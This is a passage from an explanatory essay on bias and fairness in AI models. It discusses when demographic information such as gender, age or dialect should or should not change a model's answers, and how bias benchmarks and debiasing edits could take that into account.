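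Looking up real statistics, as Nizam and Davis's system does, would have prevented Gemini's worst mistakes. But it would also reproduce existing inequality whenever someone asks for a picture of a present-day doctor, which the added diversity was meant to avoid.

### Should a model treat groups alike?

Most tests of bias assume that a model should give the same answer whatever the person's gender or race. Hirota and colleagues defend this standard for tasks that have nothing to do with the user's appearance. A photograph doesn't reveal how much physics somebody knows, so a model that gives women simpler explanations must be relying on a stereotype. But their standard lets a model match a character's gender to the user's, as long as it doesn't change the character's job.

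However, the team left age out of the study because a good explanation for a child should be simpler than one for an adult. A similar argument sometimes applies to gender. A woman who asks which cancer screenings she needs should get a different answer than her brother would, and a model that didn't associate ovarian cancer with women would be less useful and possibly dangerous.

To treat a witness fairly, a model must use the witness's dialect to understand what they say but ignore it when judging their honesty. In African American Language (AAL), for example, "he be driving" means that he drives regularly, not that he is driving now. A model has to recognise the dialect to summarise such a statement accurately.

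It is harder to agree on whether to remove associations that reflect real average differences. Women hold 27.5% of US jobs in computing, so an embedding that places "computer programmer" closer to "he" than to "she" reflects a true statistic. Bolukbasi and colleagues accept that such an association could be useful in some applications, but they recommend a neutral embedding in most cases because a program could amplify the stereotype. A critic could reply that this makes the model less accurate about the world.

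Both sides have a point, because a fact can be relevant to one question and irrelevant to another. A model should be able to give the 27.5% figure if somebody asks about the labour market. The figure has no bearing on whether a particular woman can program, especially when the model has her résumé. But people have often defended stereotypes as real differences, so a developer who allows exceptions to equal treatment should have to show that the difference exists and that the task requires taking it into account.

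A test that scores identical answers for every group as better can't distinguish a model that avoids stereotypes from one that has lost useful knowledge. A better test would include some questions where the group should make no difference to the answer and some where it should. Edits to a model's internal representations should also depend on the task. A company could reasonably remove information about gender when a model ranks job applicants, but keep it when the same model answers questions about cancer.
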